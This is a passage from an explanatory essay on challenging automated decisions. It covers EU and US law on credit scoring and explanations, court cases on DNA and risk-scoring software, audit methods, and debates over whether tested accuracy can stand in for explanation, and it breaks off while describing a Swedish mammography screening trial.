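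In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers without human review. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022.

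Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. According to a report carried by Euronext, the company says that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

None of the conditions in Article 22 concerns accuracy. A better fraud detector would have suspended fewer honest drivers, but the suspensions would still have had no human reviewer. A reviewer who sees only a score and a statement that the system is 84% accurate isn't much use either. To find a mistake, the reviewer needs the person's file, the reasons for the output and permission to disagree with it.

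### Trade secrets and the logic of a score

People can challenge an automated decision more effectively if they know how the system reached it. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but credit agencies have long argued that their formulas are trade secrets.

The Court of Justice addressed both points on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An agency that considers some of the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four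 weeks to supply the information.

The judges did not think a complex formula would count as meaningful information. They suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, which, on Freiesleben and colleagues' analysis, proves at most an error about somebody similar. But it can help her find errors in her data. If she learns that an income of £35,000 would have changed the decision and she earns £42,000, she knows something in her file needs checking.

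German courts had been more protective of secrecy. According to LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court judgment, they had treated SCHUFA's algorithms and the weights it gives to data as trade secrets, based on a 2014 Federal Court of Justice ruling. The public knew only general points, for example that defaults and frequent changes of address lower a score.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court decided four cases in which people had demanded to know how SCHUFA had arrived at their scores. SCHUFA had already sent each of them their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. Schebitz (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the tables included each score, the estimated probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data.

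SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court's reasons help future claimants. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, summarises them:

- If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other.
- A general claim of secrecy does not release it from that duty.
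- Six regional appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers.
- The duty may not cover the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

The court sent the cases back to Dresden, where judges must check whether each score was decisive. The claimants must also rewrite two requests that the court found too vague.

Proving that a score was decisive can be hard. In June 2025 the Nuremberg appeal court put that burden on the applicant and did not require the agency to help, reasoning that the agency cannot see how its customers decide either (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). The lender that refused the applicant does know, so she should ask it in writing how much the score counted before she demands an explanation from the agency.

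### New rights for borrowers and the AI Act

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose new rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers rights in addition to those in the GDPR. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) considers Article 18(8) the central provision for credit scoring. This provision entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their views and ask the lender to review the decision.

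These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so she doesn't have to prove that the decision was fully automated. The directive also restricts the lender to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If the lender operated in the EU, she could argue that model A's use of postcodes breaks this rule. The lender might answer that a postcode indicates financial circumstances, and the directive's wording leaves some room for that argument.

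The EU's AI Act treats transparency, accuracy and explanation in separate articles:

| Article | Requirement for high-risk systems | Who must meet it | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions and information for interpreting the output | The system's provider | The organisation using the system |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | The system's provider | The organisation using the system |
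| 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision | The organisation using the system | The affected person |

A provider that proves its system accurate has addressed part of Article 15, but the employer or agency that uses the system still owes an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even when a recruiter makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not provide a right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that borrowers must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

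Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, all three articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 15, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The dates in force can be confirmed in the current text of the act.

According to Rijo, the UK has generally allowed significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026 if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. California's duties for automated decision-making start on 1 January 2027. Colorado's 2026 statute, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, is due to apply from the same day. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct wrong data and request human review after an adverse one. Applicants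 in Colorado can find the deadlines and exceptions in the enacted text.

### Explanations or justifications

None of these laws defines exactly what a good explanation contains. Górski argues that lenders who supply technical output, such as feature weights, create a "regulatory fiction" in which they formally comply but the applicant learns nothing she can use. For example, a model may give income half the weight on average, even though credit history decided her case.

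Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as judges do. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting the two, not to describe the brain activity or passing moods that led to the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert cannot just report that the expert has decided, and a bank should not just cite a credit score. A suitable letter would describe the types of data used, why they are relevant, how the lender built the profile and how it used the profile in this decision. Górski takes this list from guidelines that the European Data Protection Board has endorsed.

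This argument is right about what technical explanations leave out. An applicant who wants to dispute the use of house moves, for example, needs the lender's defence of the practice as well as a number. The evidence that people cannot use technical explanations is less direct. In Górski's own studies, lawyers struggled to make sense of machine-generated explanations, such as passages with the most influential words marked. Loan applicants who receive a short list of reasons in plain words might do better.

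A justification without a faithful explanation also has a serious weakness, because the lender can write a good justification after making the decision. If the borrower whose file contained a stranger's default had received a letter saying only that he could not afford the repayments, the letter would have been true but would have kept him from finding the mistake.

The comparison with judges has a similar limit. Someone who appeals a ruling can challenge the judge's stated reasons, and the ruling may be overturned if those reasons are wrong. But if a lender's stated reasons played no part in the system's output, refuting them doesn't address what caused the refusal. Górski expects that language models could help write justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models generate false statements. That would make it even more important to compare the refusal letter with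 what the system did. An applicant needs to know which factors produced her score so that she can check them, and why their use is justified so that she can dispute it.

### Letting people question the model

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person who learns her risk score was 0.73 understands the decision in a sense, but cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. The organisation also chooses what to explain. Stewart proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation", which would let her submit altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes. She would not see the model's code, and she could use the right before going to court or hiring a lawyer. The proposal resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

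A US hiring case shows how changing one input can produce evidence of discrimination. According to the complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman who had applied with her real date of birth. When she applied again with a more recent date and otherwise identical details, the company offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected older applicants, and iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023.

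Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, or 93%. Those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Six cases against online platforms failed despite access because US law shields platforms from liability.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes success. People with strong cases may get more evidence, and weak cases may never reach a court. One researcher classified all the cases, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Challengers who can do that already have a better case. The 9% for the no-access group is also very uncertain because that group had only 11 completed cases.

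The argument for the right is stronger than the statistics. Someone who cannot test an explanation depends on the honesty and competence of the organisation she is challenging. The main objection is that unlimited queries would let competitors copy a model and let applicants find answers that get them approved without making them more likely to repay. Stewart would vary access according to the stakes and, in high-risk areas, require people to go through licensed representatives. A lender could also limit each applicant to a few dozen queries based on her own file, which is plenty for checking an income figure.

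Even with this right, she would learn only what the model does. If she raises her income in a query and the refusal becomes an approval, she still has to prove that she earns the higher amount.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already require what-if access and information about disagreement between models. They rely on the rights to an explanation and to express a view, and on a recital stating that organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The argument is reasonable, but the regulation mentions neither measure, so an applicant should ask for both without assuming that a court would order them.

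### The steps of a challenge

A person who wants to contest a decision can take these steps in order. The legal rights in steps 1 to 3 and 7 are European, but people elsewhere can make the same requests.

1. Ask in writing whether software made or influenced the decision, which company produced any score, and how much the score counted. Request a human review in the same letter, and note any deadline.
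2. Ask the lender and any credit agency for the data they used, including data from other sources.
3. Ask for the main factors behind the decision, how they counted against each other, and what different data would have changed the result. A reply that gives only the system's accuracy does not answer this request.
4. Compare the data with bank statements, contracts and other records. If something is wrong, send proof and ask the lender to run the application again with the correct data.
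5. Send documents about relevant facts that the system did not consider, and explain why they change the picture.
6. Ask how close the result was to the threshold and whether equally good versions of the model agree. If the lender has never checked, ask the reviewer to rely less on the score.
7. If the lender or agency claims trade secrecy, ask it to submit the material to the data protection authority or a court. If it rejects the challenge, ask for written reasons that address each point, then complain to the authority or take legal advice.
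8. If the data are right and the reviewer has considered everything, ask about recourse. Before paying off a debt or changing jobs to qualify, ask whether that change alone would be enough and whether the lender will still be using the same model.

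## Giving courts and overseers enough to check the system

An applicant who contests one refusal mainly needs her own file and the reasons for her score. A judge or regulator has to decide whether anyone should rely on the system at all, and the fault may be in software that applicants never see. To hold the organisation accountable, an outsider must be able to find out what system it ran, whether the system worked as described, and who is responsible for any fault.

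The Dutch probation services failed to give courts and overseers enough to check OxRec. The tool's entry in the public register was accurate, but nobody could tell from it that the software staff were using had the wrong formulas.

### What each level of access can detect

| Access | What the outsider gets | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Test reports, selection rates | Poor accuracy, large gaps between groups | Anything the organisation did not measure or publish |
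| Queries | Outputs for made-up applications | Dependence on a feature, results that contradict the published formula | Rare faults, use of a different system on real applicants |
| Records | Logs of real decisions, version history, bug reports | Changes since the last test, decisions that do not match the system's output | Faults that nobody recorded |
| Source code | The program as people wrote it | Undisclosed steps, wrong formulas | Mistakes that are hard to see by reading, rules learned from data |
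| Model internals | The numbers learned in training, and the activations | How strongly the model responds to a feature | Wrong data about an applicant, criteria that nobody can justify |

Most outsiders get only published results, such as New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. Companies often refuse to disclose more, citing trade secrecy, as credit agencies have in Europe.

One kind of access doesn't guarantee the others. An auditor who has the source code may still lack the logs, and so be unable to tell which version produced a given refusal. Source code is also less informative about a model that learned its rules from data. The lender's code for model A contains a training procedure and a scoring procedure, but the heavy weight on postcode appears only in the numbers that training produced. A lawyer who asks only for "the source code" could receive all of it and still not know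 how the model scores anyone, so the request should include the trained model and whatever is needed to run it.

### DNA software in State v. Pickett

Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. The DNA samples from two guns did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to one of the guns and to a ski mask. The program reports a likelihood ratio:

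LR = probability of the DNA data if this person contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

With a ratio of 10,000, the data are 10,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed.

Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, which considered it a trade secret, offered a supervised inspection. An expert could read the 170,000 lines under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, and would automatically owe $1 million for breaching the agreement. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the state's expert witness, estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all the code.

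In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed a trial judge's refusal to order fuller access to TrueAllele's code. Prosecutors had relied on 36 validation studies, but none examined whether the code carried out the published method correctly. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a group that works on justice and technology, pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. Eighteen other courts had denied requests for independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges gave those rulings little weight because later courts had repeated an early ruling without looking closely at who ran the studies.

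The court also argued that a likelihood ratio is unusually hard to test because there is no true value to compare it with, whereas a tester can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood sample. The judges concluded that the closest substitute is to check whether the code does what the science requires.

This is correct about a single sample, but testers can still check the program's ratios as a group. If the program's probabilities are right, the ratio averages 1 among people who did not contribute, so no more than 1 in x of them should get a ratio of x or higher. A tester could compare samples with a million known non-contributors and see whether more than about 100 of them score 10,000 or above. But nobody can run enough comparisons to check a ratio in the sextillions, and a good overall result can hide a fault that affects only unusual samples.

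The court held that a defendant who shows a specific need may examine the source code of new DNA software like TrueAllele, along with records of its testing, design, bugs and changes. This right applies at the hearing where a judge decides whether the evidence is reliable enough to use. The defendant examines the material under a protective order, which restricts who sees it and what they do with it. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable.

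### Whether reading code finds the errors

The New Jersey Appellate Division drew on the history of two other DNA programs. One was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's chief medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. When a federal judge made the code available, reviewers found that the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculation without alerting the user. The published descriptions did not mention this step, and FST had passed several validation studies. The examiner's office stopped using FST.

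The second program was STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The court wrote that analysts had discovered errors in it after its makers had to reveal the code. Two weeks later, the makers replied that no code review had found any of the 14 known faults in released versions (STRmix, 2021). Users or staff had noticed three because of odd results, and people had found the other eleven by separately recalculating the program's intermediate results. Outside reviewers had inspected the code three times and missed faults in it.

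The makers also disputed how much harm the errors had done. One fault led a laboratory in Queensland, Australia, to reissue 24 witness statements. It reissued them all before the cases came to court, and the ratios changed only slightly, if at all. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 in which the same fault had taken effect.

The opinion is inconsistent on this point, because a later passage accepts that testing had found STRmix's errors first. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider and also argued that testing had found the errors, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

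The STRmix record is good evidence that reading code is an unreliable way to find mistakes, but it is weaker evidence in favour of ordinary accuracy tests. Recalculating intermediate results requires the formulas and a record of each step, which a list of final outputs does not contain. An accuracy test could also miss a fault that changes the ratio only slightly, because most contributors would still be identified as contributors. Code review is well suited to finding a different kind of fault, such as FST's undisclosed step, because a reviewer can compare the program with the published method line by line.

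### What the defence found in the Caneiro case

The same New Jersey court reversed the convictions in *State v. Rochat* in 2022 because prosecutors had not shown that FST was generally accepted, according to Midpage. The argument has also spread to facial recognition. Law.co's *State v. Tybear Miles* describes how a trial judge ordered the disclosure of thirteen items, including source code, and how the state Supreme Court agreed to take up the dispute.

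The fullest test of code access so far came in the prosecution of Paul Caneiro for the 2018 killing of his brother's family. Two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix, and the defence had access to the code of both. After twelve days of testimony and argument, Judge Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, ruled that prosecutors could use the results.

The code reviews were limited. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer, had three days with the older version in November 2022 but could not build a working copy of it. The judge found that Adams had not asked for the available help and had told nobody about the problem for eight months. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, read parts of both versions and called the code "quite good". The defence had hired him only for a general assessment, so he did not search for bugs or run the program. The defence conceded that it had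 found no bugs.

Lemieux wrote that surviving a code review shows only that nobody found affirmative proof of unreliability. He relied mainly on tests in which many laboratories had run STRmix on DNA mixtures from known contributors. In one published study, the ratio pointed towards 1.35% of non-contributors and away from 2.07% of true contributors. Lemieux accepted that the first kind of result is unavoidable, because some people share much of their DNA profile with a contributor by chance.

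He also gave weight to STRmix's written record of every step in its calculations. A criminologist at the California Department of Justice had found three coding errors by working through those steps by hand. In Caneiro's case, STRmix produced a ratio of 470 sextillion for DNA on a pair of jeans, and another laboratory's manual analysis had pointed to the same person.

STRmix's makers report that people noticed three faults in ordinary use and found eleven by recalculation, though some of it took place during validation. Lemieux went further than this evidence when he wrote that tests on samples of known origin had exposed every coding error in the software.

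The defence wanted STRmix to meet the engineering standards for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, which can require independent checks at each stage of development. Lemieux refused, partly because a lawyer can challenge a wrong DNA result in cross-examination, and a jury must weigh it, before anyone is convicted. But a lawyer needs enough information about the program to cross-examine effectively, which is why the Pickett court had ordered access. A jury convicted Caneiro in February 2026, and he received his sentence in May (Murdoch, 2026, *Paul Caneiro gets four consecutive life sentences with no parole*).

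### The Houston teachers' scores

The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a program that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much progress each teacher's classes made. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS, the company behind EVAAS, kept the program's equations and code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself.

The teachers' union sued, arguing that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for employment decisions and that teachers could not defend their jobs without a way to check their scores. In May 2017 a federal judge in Texas rejected the first claim, because the Constitution allows a government to use an imprecise tool if the tool has some reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. The judge let the second claim go to trial.

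A wrong score could come from a typing error or a fault in the code, and a teacher could not find either. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's score. More evidence of average accuracy would not have helped a teacher show that her own score was wrong.

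The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. This makes the public body that chose the product bear the consequences of its secrecy. The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

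### The secret risk score in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report in which COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him as high risk. Its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool weighed his interview answers and criminal record. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

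In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used for the score because it came from his own answers and public records. It also noted that other states had validated COMPAS, though Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the score.

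The court barred judges from using the tool's score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that Wisconsin has not validated it locally.

Checking the inputs would have revealed the stranger's default in the lender example, but not OxRec's swapped formulas, which produced wrong scores from correct answers. Similarly, the warnings give a judge reasons to doubt COMPAS scores in general, but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

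### What each court took testing to prove

| Case | What testing showed, in the court's view | What it left open | What the person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickett | That the DNA method might be sound | Whether the code carries out the method | Code and development records |
| Caneiro | That STRmix is reliable enough for a jury to hear the results | Whether undiscovered faults remain | Code, and each step of the calculation |
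| Houston | At most, a rational basis for a policy | Whether one teacher's score is right | Too little to verify a score |
| Loomis | Enough reliability for a minor role in sentencing | Accuracy in Wisconsin, and the weights | Only the inputs |

These differences seem to reflect how much the output counted in each decision. A DNA match can decide a murder trial and a low score could lead to a teacher losing a contract, whereas the Wisconsin court treated the risk score as one consideration among several. What the person stood to lose does not explain the differences, because Loomis was facing prison and got less access than the judge in the Houston teachers' case thought necessary to protect a job.

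That distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to enforce. A sentencing judge who has seen the words "high risk" may be influenced by them without knowing it, and an appeal court has only the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

A court may also be unable to review a system because the government has withheld too much. The Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The law allowed SyRI to combine many kinds of official records, including data on work, housing, debts and benefits. Officials could investigate anyone the software flagged as a risk, and they did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them.

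Several civil rights groups sued. The government described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of records but would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But without the model or the indicators, it could not verify the government's description or tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. The government did not appeal.

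The court did not find that SyRI was inaccurate. A good accuracy figure might have helped the government show that the system was useful, but the judges still would not have known what data the model used or whether it treated poor neighbourhoods differently. They needed to know both to decide whether the intrusion was proportionate.

The government had some reason to worry about evasion, since someone who knows the exact indicators may be able to avoid them. That is a reason to withhold the indicators from the public, but not from a judge. A protective order like the one in Pickett would limit the risk.

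### Records and proof of a fixed procedure

Overseers can answer many of their questions from good records even if nobody can explain the model. For each decision, the lender can log the application data as the system received them, the model version, the predicted risk, the threshold and the decision. If an employee overrode the result, the log should include the employee's name and reason. For each version, the lender can record the test results, the known bugs, what changed, and the name of the manager who approved it.

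An auditor can then check a logged refusal by rerunning the stated version on the stated data. If the result differs, something happened that the records do not show. With a version history, the auditor can also work out who else a fault affected, as the Dutch inspectors did when they traced OxRec's errors back to 2018.

These records help only if they last long enough. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. A borrower may take longer than six months to discover a problem, so the lender should base its own retention period on how long a challenge can take.

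An organisation can rewrite its records after a complaint. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using cryptography to prevent this. Before it makes any decisions, the lender calculates a digital fingerprint of the model:

c = H(m, r)

Here m is the model file, r is a secret random number and H is a standard function that turns them into a short code, c, which the lender gives to the regulator. Nobody can work back from c to the model, and changing even one character of the file would produce a different code. If a dispute arises, the lender hands over m and r, and the regulator recalculates c to confirm that this is the model the lender had at the start.

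A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender keep the model secret even then. The lender proves mathematically that a model with fingerprint c gives decision y for application x, and reveals nothing else about the model. If it does this for every applicant, outsiders can verify that the lender applied one fixed procedure to everyone and did not make up a rule for someone it disliked. They also need to confirm that the log is complete, for example by asking a sample of refused applicants for their letters and checking that each one is in the log.

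A fixed procedure can still be a bad one. The lender could prove that it applied model A to everyone, but model A would still refuse people largely because of their postcodes. The proof also would not show that the data were correct, so the borrower with a stranger's default in his file would get a valid proof even though the decision was based on a mistake.

Records also help establish who is responsible for a fault. A software buyer should require the vendor by contract to report bugs and changes, and to cooperate if a court or regulator wants to inspect the product. Otherwise the buyer and vendor can blame each other, and the affected person may have no access to either one's records.

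### Audits that can only query the system

Many outside auditors have no records or code and can only submit test cases. This can reveal a lot about common behaviour, such as how strongly model A responds to postcode, but rare faults are easy to miss. The STRmix fault took effect in roughly 1 of every 900 cases in South Australia and New Zealand. If an auditor submits n random cases, the chance of triggering such a fault at least once is

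1 − (1 − 1/900)ⁿ

For 100 cases, that chance is about 11%, and the auditor would need about 2,700 cases for a 95% chance. The auditor also has to know the right answer to notice that the output is wrong.

A dishonest lender is a more serious problem, because it could answer the auditor's queries with model B while using model A on its customers. Better questions wouldn't reveal the substitution, but even a small sample of real decisions probably would. The two models disagreed on 12% of the 10,000 test loans. If they disagree as often on new applicants, an auditor who resubmits 50 real applications and compares the answers with the original decisions has a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.88⁵⁰) of finding a mismatch.

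An organisation can also change its model after the audit while keeping the answers it has already given. Godinot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating properties such as the gap in approval rates between groups. The organisation can change its decisions on every case the auditor did not query, so the auditor cannot infer anything about those cases from the answers. The proof concerns a worst case, and an honest organisation can avoid the problem by depositing a fingerprint of its model before the audit.

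Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors of powerful AI systems need to do more than submit queries and read the outputs. With access to the model's internal numbers, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. They also want auditors to see documents, training data and internal test results, which suggest where to look. Companies object that this would expose their secrets, but an auditor can work on the company's own computers without taking a copy of the model. The company then has to provide a working version and someone who can fix technical problems, or the audit could end like Adams's three days with STRmix.

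## Deciding when test results are enough without an explanation

Giving auditors, courts and applicants what they need to check a system takes time and money. A lender may also have to accept a less accurate model to get one it can explain. Several philosophers and lawyers think these burdens are often too great. In their view, an organisation may use a system that has done well enough in the right tests, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

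### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and are still not sure why it helps. A doctor who withheld such drugs until the mechanism was clear would leave patients suffering needlessly.

Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than people in the comparison group.

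The philosopher Alex John London applied this lesson to AI in 2019. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that London thinks it is a mistake to put explanation before accuracy in fields where people understand the underlying causes poorly. If a hospital picks a less accurate program because its doctors can follow it, some patients will have a disease missed or undergo an unnecessary test.

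This is a strong argument for relying on trials, but a drug trial is much better evidence than the lender's test result of 84%. A drug trial compares what happens to patients who take the drug with what happens to similar patients who don't. The patient and the doctor also want the same result. The lender's test measures how well model A separates good loans from bad ones, which doesn't help an applicant much if they were refused but would have repaid.

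### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability depends not only on test scores but also on how people specified, coded and maintained the program, and on expert knowledge of the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on an accuracy test and still count as unreliable, because experts do not accept facial structure as a sign of criminality.

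Durán and Jongsma also argue against using programs to explain other programs. Suppose a hospital uses a second program to show which parts of a skin image led the first one to diagnose cancer. The explanation is clear, but the doctor still needs a reason to believe that it describes the first program accurately, and the second program is opaque too.

The argument is partly right. It does not apply to readable models such as scorecards, but an explanation of an opaque model should be believed only after someone has tested it, which they can do by experimenting on the system.

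Even Durán and Jongsma call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for deciding what a doctor should do, because a trustworthy diagnosis does not establish what the patient wants or who is responsible for the treatment. Citing them to show that a tested system needs nothing else omits this part of their argument.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, address regulators. They want validation to be a central part of AI regulation, with independent bodies testing high-risk systems before and after release. They sort systems by two properties:

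| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The best case, but often limited to simpler models or lower stakes | Acceptable with testing, audits and liability for harm |
| **Not shown to be valid** | Suitable for supervised trials, not for high-stakes use | The most dangerous, and sometimes worth banning |

The table is a reminder that a clear explanation does not make an untested system safe. Their claim that validation is usually cheaper than explanation is less well supported, because they give no cost figures for either. They also use "validation" broadly, to include fairness and legal compliance, and would still require developers to invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. For the lender, switching to its best readable model would cost about 5% of its earnings.

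### Explanations that mislead

The case for relying on tests is stronger if the available explanations are poor. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that after-the-fact explanations often fail to guide people's actions or give the actual reasons for a decision.

They invent a law school that admits students using two numbers, an entrance test score and a college grade average out of 4. On 150 made-up applicants, a simple formula makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line works well for typical applicants. But according to the line, an applicant with a very high test score of 175 needs a grade average of only about 3.0, while the network requires about 3.4. A rejected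 applicant with that score who relied on the line and raised her average from 2.8 to 3.1 would be rejected again.

A program such as LIME can avoid this error by fitting a new line near each applicant. Different students then receive different formulas, but these can all be true, because a curve has a different slope at each point. Babic and Cohen therefore go too far when they call the explanations insincere because the formulas differ. The practical problem is that the student cannot tell how far from her own results the description still holds.

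They also want organisations to start with a readable model and to use an opaque one only with some evidence that it suits the task better. In criminal justice and the allocation of donated organs, they would accept a less accurate model so that people can see the real reasons for a decision.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

A human loan officer may form an impression of an applicant in seconds, partly from how well dressed he is, and later give a different reason in good faith. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Officials normally justify a decision by naming the few considerations that mattered most. Nobody asks them to explain what happened in their brains, so it would be inconsistent to demand the equivalent from a machine.

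This is a good argument against requiring lenders to describe a network's internal calculations to applicants, but it does not support giving applicants only an accuracy figure. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation and dispute only what form it should take. A lender that gave only a figure such as "84%" would be offering less than Zerilli and colleagues expect of an ordinary official.

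Other philosophers reject the comparison. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and that if so, nobody should demand more transparency from it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, dispute the second premise, arguing that higher standards for algorithms are justified in some situations.

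Babic and Cohen give a persuasive reason to hold automated systems to a stricter standard than people. It would be unfair to require people to report the true causes of their choices, because they often do not know them. A lender, however, can meet this standard by choosing a readable model, which makes the true reasons for its decisions available. This argument is not persuasive for tasks such as reading scans, where a readable model may perform much worse.

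*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), which has two of the same authors, comes closer to doing without explanations. It argues that people can trust an opaque model if it is reliable and somebody can give a good ethical justification for the benefits and harms of using it. It compares this to an appeal judge, who reviews the reasons in a ruling without investigating what privately moved the trial judge. It adds that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. For example, nobody should accept a procedure for allocating organs that penalised patients who drive red sports cars, even if it were simple enough for everyone to follow.

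The 2023 article gives a good counterexample to this view. A racist judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse each time, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each ruling looks legitimate on its own. Babic and colleagues could answer that their kind of justification includes the pattern of outcomes, which would reveal the judge's bias. But that pattern would not reveal that a stranger's default had been recorded in one borrower's file, because a single mistake doesn't create a pattern.

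### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for using a system without an explanation comes from studies of what happens when people use it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results of such a study in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system sent some scans to one radiologist and the rest to two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

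The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due.

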